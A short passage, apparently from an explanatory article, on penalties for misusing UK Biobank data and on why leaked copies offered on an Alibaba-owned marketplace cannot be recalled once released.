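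| Deliberate sale or transfer | Permanent ban for the person, an end to all the institution's licences, and a report to the police or regulator |

None of these penalties can retrieve a leaked copy. Two governments helped UK Biobank, and the marketplace's owner, Alibaba, removed the listings within about a week. But UK Biobank still has to take the hospitals' word that nobody kept the data. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre welcomed the decision to stop downloads because it dealt with a weakness "built on trust". A custodian should send out a copy of a transcript only if it could accept that copy becoming public.
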